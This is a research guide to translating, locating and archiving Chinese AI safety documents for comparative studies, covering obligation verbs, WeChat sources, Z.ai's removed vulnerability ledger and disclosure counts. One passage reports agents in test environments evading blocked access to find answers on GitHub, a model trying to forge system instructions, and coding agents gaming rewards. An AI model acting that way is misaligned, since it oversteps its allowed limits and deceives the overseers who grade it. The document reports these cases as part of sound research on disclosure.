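The sentence about extremists and terrorists learning how to make weapons opens with "Without insufficient management", which literally means that they may learn this when management is sufficient. Most people will notice the double negative and work out what the translator meant, but a program that extracts conditions from text might not. China Daily (2025) translated the condition correctly as "If not effectively governed" but left out missiles, which the Chinese text includes with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The newspaper put its version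 in quotation marks as the framework's words, so the same Chinese sentence now has two English "quotations".

The testing sentence has the greatest effect on a comparison. "Will be required to" sounds like it announces a regulation, but the Chinese has no word for "require" and no future marker. Since the sentence is in a list of recommended measures, "developers should test regularly" would be a fair translation. Someone coding the English text could record testing as mandatory when TC260 had only recommended it in a non-binding document.

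The difference is small for 不排除. In the Chinese, TC260 says only that it does not exclude a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, while "may" states more plainly that the leap is possible. A researcher checking whether the framework covers the scenario would reach the same answer with either wording, but the wording matters when grading how likely each issuer thinks the danger is. Even then, 不排除 is not equivalent to a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability after testing a model, because TC260 is talking about the future and reports no test.

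The remaining differences don't all point in one direction:

- Under the weapons heading, the Chinese says that extremists *will* (将) exploit the knowledge if nobody controls it, but the English says that they "may be able to" acquire it. This makes the danger sound less certain.
- The Chinese heading on AI escaping control puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which suggests some distance from the idea. The English heading drops them.
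- 人工智能失控事件, incidents in which people lose control of AI, becomes "incidents where AI loses control". In the English, the AI is the one losing control.
- The English text marks each measure as coming from version 2.0. The Chinese text omits these credits, so a Chinese reader could take TC260's recommendations for Li's.

In the last case, the translation is more informative than the original, so even a researcher who can read Chinese has a reason to look at the English.

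### Whose English it is

CISS published these sentences but probably did not translate them. In October 2025, two months before the glossary came out, Sheehan and Singer quoted the official English of version 2.0. Their quotations include the full phrase about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, the statement that extremists and terrorists "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge", and "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities". The glossary uses exactly the same words for all three. Two independent translators would be unlikely to agree so closely, so CISS most likely copied TC260's English.

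If so, TC260 itself softened "will" to "may be able to", and it probably also chose "uncontrolled risks" for 失控风险. But Sheehan and Singer don't quote "Without insufficient management", so that error could have been in TC260's file, or somebody at CISS could have introduced it while copying or editing. The regulator attached the bilingual file to its notice of 15 September 2025, and a researcher should check the sentence there before blaming either body in print.

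The example also shows how a label such as "CISS translation" can mislead readers into thinking a translation is independent. A university centre published the text, but most of the wording seems to be official. A researcher who cited the TC260 file and the CISS glossary as two sources for the same English would be counting one translation twice.

### Words that carry obligation

China's national rules for drafting standards, GB/T 1.1-2020, assign fixed meanings to a few verbs. 应 marks a requirement, 宜 a recommendation and 可 a permission. Laws and regulations have their own conventions and usually express a duty with 应当.

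| Word | Where the meaning is fixed | Meaning | Matching English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 应 | National standards | Requirement | shall |
| 宜 | National standards | Recommendation | should |
| 可 | National standards | Permission | may |
| 应当 | Laws and regulations | Legal duty | shall, must |

Most mistakes come from 应, which means "shall" in a national standard. It is easily mistranslated as "should" because both 应 and 应当 can mean "ought to" in everyday Chinese. In an invented clause, 提供者应公布测试结果, the correct translation is "providers shall publish test results". Using "should" would turn this requirement into advice, because "should" marks a recommendation in the English of international standards. Translating 宜 as "shall" is the opposite mistake and turns advice into a requirement. If the clause had 可 instead of 应, "providers may publish" would give them permission, while "providers can publish"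 might only mean that they are able to.

How binding a provision is depends on the document as well as the verb. In a recommended standard, 应 marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity, but following the standard is usually voluntary. In a law, 应当 is mandatory. A dataset therefore needs separate columns for the verb and the force of the document. If it recorded only the verb, a "shall" from a voluntary standard and a "shall" from a statute would get the same score.

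The drafting rules cover only standards, so 应 in a company's policy may have its everyday meaning, "ought to". The rules also don't cover TC260's governance frameworks, which are technical documents rather than national standards. People who write standards may well keep the same usage when they write a framework, but a coder can't assume they do.

Counting these characters by computer doesn't work, because Chinese is written without spaces and both 应 and 可 also appear inside other words. In the Chinese text of the four measures in Li's entry, 应 occurs five times, once each in "application" (应用), "emergency" (应急) and "response" (响应), and twice in "dealing with" (应对). 可 occurs seven times, in "trustworthy" (可信), "reliable" (可靠), "controllable" (可控) and "possibly" (可能). A crude search would count five requirements and seven permissions in a passage that contains neither.

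### Sentences without a subject or a modal verb

Chinese policy writing often consists of verb phrases with no stated subject, such as "strengthen management" or "promote consensus". Readers of Chinese work out from the heading and the type of document who is supposed to act. A translator into English usually has to name somebody or switch to the passive. Suppose a company's policy contains the line 定期开展红队测试, literally "regularly carry out red-team testing". All four of these translations are grammatical:

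| English | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| We regularly carry out red-team testing | The company already does this |
| We will regularly carry out red-team testing | The company promises to do this |
| Developers should regularly carry out red-team testing | The company recommends this to the industry |
| Developers must regularly carry out red-team testing | The company is describing a rule |

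A heading such as 我们承诺 ("we commit to") above the sentence would justify the second translation. The first would be better if the sentence came from a section on the company's past work. A translator who receives only the sentence, as software often does, has to guess which translation is right.

In the passages from version 2.0 that Li quotes as measures, only the recommendation on testing has a stated subject in Chinese, "developers". The English adds "We" or "We should" to most of the others. "We drive the establishment" of principles sounds like something TC260 is already doing, and "We should tighten controls" sounds like advice, but in Chinese both have the same form, a verb phrase with no subject.

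Readers can also misunderstand "we", which nearly always means the company in a US frontier safety framework. In the English version 1.0, TC260 writes that "we should register AI systems" above some level of computing and reasoning capacity, and that "we" should use digital certificates to label systems that serve the public. Registration is a job for the authorities, so a reader who took "we" to mean developers would mistake a state policy for theirs.

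In the same text, the grammar varies within one chapter. Of the chapter's 21 lettered technical countermeasures, twelve use "should", eight are infinitive phrases such as "To use truthful, precise, objective, and diverse training data", and one combines the two. A coder who counted each "should" as a recommendation would include the rule on excluding weapons data from training but omit the rule on using truthful data, although both are in the same list. Only the Chinese text can show whether TC260 meant to treat them differently.

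The grammar of an English translation can change between versions even when the Chinese stays the same. One of TC260's principles has had the same Chinese heading since 2025, 可信应用、防范失控. The glossary's English for it is "Ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control" in version 2.0 and "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" in version 3.0. Someone comparing only the English might think TC260 had weakened an instruction into a description.

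### Judging machine translation

A published accuracy score for machine translation is useful only if the test resembled the researcher's own translation task. WMT, the best-known annual competition for translation systems, has relied largely on news and other general text. A system can do well on such text and still confuse 应 with 宜, because the difference seldom matters in news articles. A more relevant score would cover Chinese-to-English translation of legal or policy documents. It would also come from the model the researcher plans to use, since developers replace their models every few months.

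Average scores can hide the errors that matter most. In one common grading method, trained reviewers deduct 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so one major error counts the same as five minor ones. But a major error such as "Without insufficient management" reverses a claim, while five clumsy word choices may not change any. For a comparison of safety policies, the useful figure is the share of coded claims that would get a different code because of the translation.

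Terminology consistency is easier to measure. If a Chinese term occurs $N$ times and its most frequent English translation accounts for $n_{\max}$ of them, then

$$C=\frac{n_{\max}}{N}$$

In the passages that Li quotes from version 2.0, the six uses of *shikong* are translated as "loss of control" four times (once with hyphens), "uncontrolled" once and "loses control" once, so $C = 4/6$, or about 0.67. Someone at TC260 or CISS presumably checked this text, so its score is a useful baseline for machine translation.

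A high score doesn't prove that a translation is good, though. A program that always translated *anquan* as "security" would score 1 but be wrong in many places, because the word's meaning changes from one passage to the next. Consistency helps only with terms that have one meaning, such as the names of organizations. Software that translates a long document in pieces may instead switch from "safety" in chapter 2 to "security" in chapter 5 when the meaning of the Chinese hasn't changed.

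Researchers can test a system on their own documents. They take a random sample of passages, have a qualified translator compare the output with the Chinese, and count the passages in which the code would change. If the translator finds no such error in $n$ passages, the true error rate $p$ could still be above zero. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

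The true error rate could thus be about 3% even after a perfect result on 100 passages. In a study with 300 coded claims, as many as nine could be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for an overview of an industry, but not for the claim that one named company has no policy on biological weapons.

### A checking procedure

The team should agree on a glossary before anyone codes a document. The glossary should give one English translation for each term with a single meaning. *Anquan* and *shikong* need several translations, with a note on when each applies and an instruction to keep the Chinese word if the context doesn't show which one fits. The glossary should also include words of obligation, with separate entries for standards, laws and company policies, and the names of organizations, so that CnAISDA isn't recorded as both a network and an association. If the team changes an entry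 after coding has begun, it has to go back to the documents it has already coded.

A second translator should then work on a sample of passages without seeing the first translator's English or the published one. Somebody who has just read "will be required to" will find it harder to notice that the Chinese has no such words. The team can measure how far the two agree with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

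$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two translators label each of 200 passages as a commitment or not, each finds 140 commitments, and they agree on 170 passages. Then $p_o = 170/200 = 0.85$ and $p_e = 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, so $\kappa = (0.85 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58)$, or about 0.64. That is respectable, but the 30 disputed passages are more useful than the score. They are likely to be the ones with missing subjects or an unclear *anquan*, and the team should discuss each of them.

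Back-translation means having someone who has not seen the original translate the English back into Chinese, then comparing the result with the source. It makes obligations added in translation easy to spot. For example, "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing" would come back with 要求 ("require"), which the original lacks.

Back-translation works less well for nonsense. A back-translator who meets "Without insufficient management" may guess what the writer meant and produce a sensible Chinese sentence, which would hide the mistake. The check fails completely where English makes a distinction that Chinese does not. "Safety assessment" and "security assessment" both go back into Chinese as 安全评估, so the result matches the original whichever one the translator chose. "Autonomous and controllable", the misleading literal translation of 自主可控, would also be translated back as 自主可控.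 The check is also weaker when one language model translates in both directions, because it may misinterpret a term the same way each time.

The most useful safeguard is also the cheapest, which is to put the Chinese beside every coded claim. A record for the testing sentence could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 开发者定期进行测试 |
| Document | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as quoted by Tsinghua CISS |
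| Published English | "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing" |
| Researcher's English | Developers regularly carry out tests |
| Who acts | Developers |
| Word of obligation | None |
| Force of the document | Non-binding |
| Code | Testing recommended |

The quotation should include the heading and the subject, because the verb phrase alone is as ambiguous to someone reading the spreadsheet as it was to the translator. If the record includes the Chinese, a critic who disagrees with the code "recommended" can change that code without repeating the study. A critic who saw only the published English, "will be required to", would conclude that the researcher had understated the obligation.

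## Where developers publish safety documents and how to keep copies

A researcher can show the Chinese text beside a coded claim only if somebody has kept a copy of that text. The word "unavailable", which comparisons often use for a missing document, covers at least five situations, and each requires a different search.

| Situation | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Public, but only in Chinese | The 2025 generative AI standard, before CSET translated it |
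| On WeChat or another platform, not on the issuer's own site | CAICT's notice of its first safety benchmark results, cited from WeChat |
| Published and later removed | Z.ai's ledger of software vulnerabilities |
| Inside a paper, model card, company filing or standards annex | The safety evaluation published with DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper |
| Never made public | Incident reports that companies send to the Chinese authorities |

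A document's status can also change within weeks, so any record of a missing document needs a date. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian IT company noze, records that the page for Z.ai's new model GLM-5.3 on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, returned a "not found" error on 18 August 2026. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had launched the model on 14 August and promised to release the weights two weeks later, so the page didn't exist yet.

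### Chinese texts without English, and late standards

According to CSET, China finalized the generative AI standard in April 2025 and publicized it two months later. CSET published its translation in May 2026. Other translators may have been quicker, but anyone who relied on CSET would have waited about eleven months after the Chinese text became public.

Two companion standards, one on data annotation (labelling training data) and one on data for pre-training and fine-tuning, were harder to get. China finalized both in April 2025, but by 19 December 2025 CSET had not seen a public full text of either. CSET calls this a step backward in transparency and says the standards body often delays new generative AI safety standards for months.

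In the meantime, English readers had only the drafts. CSET published its translation of the annotation draft on 28 October 2025, almost nineteen months after the Chinese draft and six months after the final version replaced it. A researcher who found this translation could easily have cited it as the current standard. Drafts and final texts can differ in ways that affect a comparison, so the safest course is to cite the draft as a draft and note that the final text was not public as of a given date.

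Three dates are useful for each standard: when the authorities issued it, when it takes effect, and when the full text became public. Readers can't reasonably expect a company's policy to quote a standard before the text is public, unless the company's staff helped draft it.

### WeChat posts

Companies and government bodies publish through official accounts (公众号) on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and many announcements appear there first.

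*Chinese AISI Counterparts* shows what a researcher could miss by ignoring WeChat. The survey cites CAICT's own website for its longer reports, but cites a WeChat post of 10 April 2024 for the first results of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark. That post is the survey's evidence that the benchmark apparently checks whether a model makes "appeals for rights", which may indicate concern about loss of control. The survey also cites WeChat for a call by CAICT and Concordia AI for examples of good practice in frontier AI safety. These texts may also have been published elsewhere, so the issuer's site is still worth searching.

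Several features of WeChat make its posts hard to find and keep:

- **Search.** General search engines cover official accounts poorly. WeChat's own search is better, but it works mainly inside the app, as does browsing an account's older posts.
- **Access.** Most article links open in an ordinary browser. Opening an account to use the search requires a phone number and sometimes help from an existing user, and what a user can see may depend on where the account is registered.
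- **Deletion.** The publisher or WeChat can remove a post at any time, and the link then leads to a short notice.
- **Editing.** Publishers can correct a small number of characters after publication. That is enough to change 应 ("shall") to 宜 ("should").
- **Images.** Results often appear as pictures of tables, which text searches miss. The pictures load only as the reader scrolls, so an automatic copy may leave them out.

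The notice on a deleted post can help explain what happened. 该内容已被发布者删除 means the publisher deleted the content, while 此内容因违规无法查看 means the content can't be viewed because of a rule violation. In the first case, the publisher may still have deleted the post because an official asked it to.

WeChat sometimes shows visitors a page where they must prove they are human, and an automatic archiving service may save that page instead of the article. Researchers should open the archived copy before relying on it.

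CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) is a good model. It translates a draft law that legal scholars posted on WeChat, and it gives the addresses of both the post and a copy in the citation archive Perma. Readers could still check the English against the Chinese if the scholars deleted their post.

AGORA also has a copy of CSET's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, collected on 25 October 2024. AGORA warns that the copy may lack the translators' notes, which CSET uses to explain choices such as "safety" over "security".

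### Z.ai's vulnerability ledger

Z.ai's ledger, a public count of flaws that its models had helped find in other people's software, is the clearest case of a Chinese developer publishing safety information and then taking it down. It went online on 14 August 2026, the day the company announced GLM-5.3, as the defensive side of that announcement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

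The Chinese page was headed 披露账本 ("disclosure ledger") and had a switch to English. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the English name as the "Z.ai Security Disclosure Ledger". A copy of the Chinese ledger page from launch day has these totals:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities recorded | 2,436 |
| Already public | 53 |
| Not yet public | 2,383 |
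| Critical | 107 |
| High severity | 990 |
| Medium severity | 1,286 |
| Low severity | 53 |
| Open-source projects affected | 269 |

Only about 2% of the findings were public. This is normal in coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the software's maintainers first and publishes details after they have had time to fix the flaw. The copy shows six recent entries, all marked as disclosed, for software including the Linux kernel, Apple's Safari browser and the FreeBSD operating system.

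Partner teams contributed to the findings alongside GLM-5.3. When noze read the ledger on 18 August, the totals had not changed, and a list of contributors credited 1,364 findings, or 56%, to the company Clouditera Security. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities had submitted 325 and 212 respectively, and the security firm NSFOCUS had submitted 205. One of the six visible entries has a Chinese database number that appears to date from May 2026, three months before GLM-5.3 came out. An earlier model or a development version may have found that flaw, so "vulnerabilities found by GLM models and partner teams" is a safer description than "vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3".

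Colville later reported that the ledger had disappeared from Z.ai's website, and that Z.ai now says there that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. He also reported that Z.ai had claimed the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. That claim fits the page if "listed" means "described in detail", because the page's count also included the other 2,383.

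Colville doesn't say when the ledger was removed or give a reason from the company. The ledger was online on 18 August, so it was removed between then and the publication of his article, which mentions an event of 30 September. 凤凰网's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026), an article by the technology outlet 爱范儿, repeated the totals on 15 October without mentioning a removal. The writer could have taken the numbers from Z.ai's launch material, so the ledger may already have been offline.

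| Statement | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai published the ledger on 14 August 2026 | Well supported | Copy of the page, Axios, noze |
| The ledger was later removed | One account | Colville |
| Z.ai says future findings will go through state databases | One account | Colville |
| The government caused the removal | Inference | Colville's interpretation, Chinese disclosure rules |
| Z.ai wanted to protect unpatched software | Conjecture | The large number of unpublished flaws |

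Colville thinks the change shows that disclosure channels are "at the mercy of the government" even when a laboratory wants to use them. China does closely regulate the disclosure of security flaws. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* describes rules that require anyone in China who finds a vulnerability to report it to the government, and that bar private experts from selling information about previously unknown flaws.

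But those rules date from 2021, five years before the ledger, so they don't explain why Z.ai opened it and then changed its mind. Officials may have objected, Z.ai's lawyers may have decided that the state databases were safer, or the partners who had submitted most of the findings may have preferred another channel. The reference to state databases doesn't show whether anybody gave an order, but it makes regulation a more likely reason than concern for unpatched software alone, since Z.ai could have dealt with that concern by hiding the counts.

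The reporters Ding and Anderson write that at about this time, in October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. A public ledger of flaws found by a Chinese model might have become awkward under such a rule. But Ding and Anderson don't connect the proposal with the ledger, which may have been removed before the ministry made it.

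After the move to state databases, anyone with the archived page can still look up the flaws in its six visible entries. All six already had the international CVE numbers that security researchers use, and five also had numbers from CNNVD, one of China's national vulnerability databases. But the databases are unlikely to show, as the ledger did, how many flaws Z.ai and its partners had found in total, how serious they were, and how many were waiting for a fix. A database entry for a Linux flaw also need not include the name of the AI model that found it.

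Some findings also appear on the websites of the companies whose software is affected. According to the article on 凤凰网, Microsoft thanked "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai" in its list of security acknowledgements. Anthropic keeps its own ledger of how many reports maintainers have acknowledged and how many flaws they have patched. A comparison of the two companies' disclosure would look quite different in August 2026 and in December, so it needs to give the date each page was read.

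### What ZCode's users could check

A few weeks after the launch, Z.ai posted apologies and explanations on social media after users found that its coding assistant, ZCode, had uploaded whole code repositories to cloud servers without their consent. *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes these posts. Some were on ZCode's X account, and a researcher who checked only Z.ai's policy pages would have missed them all.

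Z.ai made ZCode's code public on 21 September. The researcher who found the uploads says that the commit history is gone (Stan, 2026, *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*). Without this record of each change to the code, outsiders can't trace when a feature was added or altered. Companies often publish internal code without its history, for instance because old versions contain passwords. If the public never had access to the history, it would count as never published rather than removed.

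Z.ai also said that an independent assessment had confirmed the deletion of users' data, and promised to release the full report soon. One of the assessors, NSFOCUS, had submitted 205 findings to Z.ai's ledger and was one of the company's partners for GLM-5.3. This relationship doesn't make the assessment wrong, but a coder should record it before accepting that the assessment was independent.

Users' posts can change just as quickly. Chengming Technology, a Chinese company, said on a Friday that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, then withdrew the statement the following Monday, citing "wrong evidence". Someone who saved only the first post would still have an accusation the company no longer stood by.

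### Papers, model cards and filings

Much of what Chinese developers disclose about safety is in documents with other purposes. For example, in September 2025, as China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, DeepSeek published an account of how its models work and how it trains them. It is among the policy documents on DeepSeek's website, titled 模型原理与训练方法说明 ("explanation of model principles and training methods"). The title doesn't contain *anquan*, so a search of titles for that word would miss it.

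The same month, *Nature* published DeepSeek's English-language paper on its reasoning model R1. The safety evaluation is in the supplementary material, which readers download separately. DeepSeek tested R1 alone and with an external risk-control system that screens conversations. In the paper's ethics statement, the company rates the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o, and says the control system raises it.

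Both ratings are useful, but they describe different products. DeepSeek's app includes the control system, while the downloadable weights contain only the model. A coder who copied the higher rating into a row about open-weight safety would credit R1 with a filter that the download lacks.

Technical papers can also contain frank accounts of things going wrong. Colville found several in papers from 2026:

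- Moonshot reported that its model Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early testing.
- Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all described agents that used the network access in their test environments to look for answers outside, including on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- DeepSeek's model reached GitHub through other channels after being denied access. It also tried to forge official system instructions.
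- Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June on how hard it is to stop coding agents from gaming their rewards.

These passages are usually in sections on training or evaluation, so a researcher who reads only the abstract and the safety section may miss them. The papers can also be selective. Moonshot discussed how difficult it was to control the agent, but not the agent's tendency to leave the test environment to look for answers. When the US start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in August in an environment that allowed access to selected websites, the model went straight to GitHub.

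A company can change what it reports from one version of a model to the next. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that Z.ai had reported no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published several for GLM-5.3. A dataset with one row per model is better than one with one row per company, because it can record both cases.

Stock exchange filings are a less obvious place to look. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) is listed in Hong Kong, where companies normally file in both Chinese and English. The exchange keeps the filings on its website, so a company can't remove its prospectus by deleting a page from its own site. The Biggish, a small news site, reports that Zhipu warns investors in its prospectus about the burden of complying with at least six Chinese AI regulations, on subjects such as content censorship and data security.

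That is a reason to open the prospectus, but it isn't evidence of how Zhipu tests its models, because risk warnings are written to inform investors about what could reduce profits. Any description of the company's safety teams or model testing is more likely to be in the section on its business, and later annual reports may update it. Alibaba and Tencent are also listed in Hong Kong, so their annual and sustainability reports are worth searching too.

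### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot in 2026

In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users cannot download and modify the full version.

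Ding and Anderson don't name a company document that sets out these important safety measures. A coder can record that the press reported a reduction in cyber abilities, but would need the company's own words to code it as a company commitment.

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports more broadly that DeepSeek carries out safety assessments and red-team testing throughout development, and that its guidance on agents recommends limited permissions and human approval for significant operations. Mint also reports that Alibaba's principles include reliability, privacy and human oversight, and that Tencent has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. It gives no title, date or language for any of these documents, so a reader can't tell whether Tencent's "framework" is a published policy or a description on a product page.

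| Company | Reported measure | Reported by | Where to look for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Flagship Qwen model released without weights | Ding and Anderson | Launch announcement, technical report |
| Alibaba | Principles on safety, privacy and human oversight | Mint | Corporate governance pages, sustainability report |
| Tencent | Cyber functions reduced in Hy4 | Ding and Anderson | Model card, technical report |
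| Tencent | Framework for data, algorithms and operations | Mint | Corporate site, sustainability report |
| Moonshot | Offensive cyber abilities reduced in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ding and Anderson | Model card, launch announcement |

The last column suggests where to start looking for documents, which may not exist. A document's language and location should stay blank in a dataset until somebody has opened the original. English quotations in a news report are weak evidence that the original is in English, because the reporter may have translated them.

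Spoken remarks are also easy to lose. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. If Tencent's written documents don't mention biological risk, a comparison could still cite the remark as one senior employee's view, but not as company policy.

### Reports that only the authorities see

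Some documents almost certainly exist that the public cannot read. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities but, as Colville notes, not to the public. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, companies must file a preliminary report, a full report within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Reportable incidents include leaks of personal information that affect at least a million people. Companies can file through several channels, including WeChat.

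So a single serious incident could produce three documents without anything appearing on the company's website. The details that signatories of the December 2024 commitments were asked to send to CAICT are similar, except that sending them was voluntary. In both cases a researcher should record that the rules or the request provide for a report, and leave open whether a particular company filed one.

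### Finding a document

The first step is to list every name the developer uses, since these can differ between sites. In August 2026, Z.ai's models were under "zai-org" on Hugging Face and "ZhipuAI" on ModelScope.

| Company | Chinese name | Models and products |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, Zhipu | 智谱 | GLM, ZCode |
| DeepSeek | 深度求索 | DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | 阿里巴巴 | Qwen, 通义千问 |
| Tencent | 腾讯 | Hy, Hunyuan, 混元 |
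| Moonshot AI | 月之暗面 | Kimi |

The researcher then combines each name with Chinese terms for the kind of document and the subject. Useful terms include 技术报告 (technical report), 模型卡 (model card), 风险管理 (risk management), 安全评估 (safety or security assessment), 红队测试 (red-team testing), 漏洞披露 (vulnerability disclosure) and 失控 (loss of control). Searching for 安全 alone returns too many results, and searching only for a translation of "frontier safety framework" misses documents that a Chinese company may have published under a different title.

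After that it helps to check the likely places in a fixed order:

1. The company's own site, including the links at the foot of the page, the policy pages and both language versions.
2. Developer documentation and the pages from which users download models.
3. The mobile app, where terms and explanations may be under "settings" or "about".
4. Official accounts on WeChat, X and other platforms, including separate accounts for products.
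5. Technical papers with their appendices and supplementary files.
6. Stock exchange filings, if the company is listed.
7. Standards websites and vulnerability databases.

The 阅读原文 ("read the original") link at the bottom of a WeChat post sometimes leads to the full document. An account's name doesn't prove that the account belongs to the company, so the researcher should check the registered owner on its profile page.

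Researchers who read only a developer's technical reports can miss important safety statements published elsewhere. For example, Z.ai explained its reasons for delaying GLM-5.3 partly in an X post, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the newspaper that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

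### Keeping a copy

The researcher should save a document the day they find it, before deciding whether it is important. A good record includes the full web address, the date and time with the time zone, the original file or page, and a screenshot showing the title and issuer. The researcher should also save a copy at an outside archive such as Perma or the Internet Archive, because critics may not trust a file that exists only on the researcher's computer.

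A file hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, makes later changes detectable. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters. Changing 应 to 宜 in the saved file would produce a completely different hash. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not who wrote the file or when it was online. The outside archive and the screenshot help with those questions.

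The researcher has to compute the hash from the saved file rather than the live page, because many web pages include a changing element such as a visitor count. Two downloads a minute apart can therefore have different hashes even though the policy is the same. For such pages, the researcher can also save the policy text by itself and compare it with later versions.

Saving one page may not be enough. The copy of Z.ai's front page has the totals but only six of the 2,436 entries. Preserving the rest would have required saving the full list and each finding's page while they were online. Similarly, a copy of a policy is incomplete without the linked appendix that contains its definitions.

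The record for the ledger might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Z.ai (智谱) |
| Chinese title | 披露账本 |
| English title | Z.ai Security Disclosure Ledger |
| Language | Chinese, with a switch to English |
| Location | A separate security site run by Z.ai |
| First seen | 14 August 2026 |
| Last seen | 18 August 2026, by noze |
| Status | Removed, according to Colville |
| Date of removal | Unknown, after 18 August |
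| Stated reason | None in Colville's account |
| Replacement | Notice that future findings will go through state databases |

Researchers leave out the "last seen" field more often than any other, and it can't be filled in afterwards. A team that checks a page every seven days can date its removal to within a week. The ledger's removal was reported at least six weeks after the ledger was last known to be online, which is too long to tell whether Z.ai acted before or after the commerce ministry's proposal.

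## What it means when no document can be found

A failed search is consistent with several quite different facts. Suppose a researcher looks for safety test results for a Chinese model and finds none. Any of these could be true:

- the developer never tested the model;
- the developer tested it and kept the results private;
- the developer published the results, and the researcher missed them;
- the researcher found the results, but the study's definition excluded them.

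Writers easily confuse publishing no safety tests with running none. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the company did not appear to have run safety tests beforehand. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says only that DeepSeek did no "documented" testing, which leaves open whether it tested privately. The post also mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek does test privately, but gives it less than a one in five chance of being true.

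What a missing document suggests also depends on the kind of test. Chinese regulators already require what Matt Sheehan calls "a battery of testing" in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, mainly of content. According to Compliance Week, they also collect information on safety controls during inspections. So if content assessments count as safety tests, it is almost certainly false to say that the developer of a public chatbot in China did none. But the developer may well not have tested whether the chatbot would help with biological weapons.

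Even specialists miss published results. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and concluded that CAICT's had shrunk in scope. He corrected this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed CAICT's July 2025 assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT had rated two of the models high risk. Ding had covered this benchmark before, so someone searching only in English will probably miss more.

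### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has published the largest count of Chinese developers' safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news article that explains the method more fully than most, divides the models into 741 product models and 116 research models.

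The main results come from a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The number of results published after launch comes from *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The two remainders are calculated from these figures.

| Releases | Number | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
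| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| – timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither matched nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |

The late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. SecurityLab says that of the nine results ready on time, four covered the model's behaviour and three included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, 93% had no published result.

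The news reports don't explain the remaining 13 releases. Most likely, SemiAnalysis found some statement about safety that didn't meet its definition, since such a release would have disclosed something but not a matching result. Only the underlying data could confirm this. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the rate only to 44 in 857, or 5.1%.

### What the definition leaves out

SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. It counted a document only if it contained a number or a substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Neither Reuters nor Arab48 says which languages SemiAnalysis searched, or whether it looked at WeChat posts, removed pages or the supplementary files of journal papers. DeepSeek's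 safety evaluation of R1 appeared in such a file eight months after the model's release, so a search that left out these sources could miss the evaluation of an important model.

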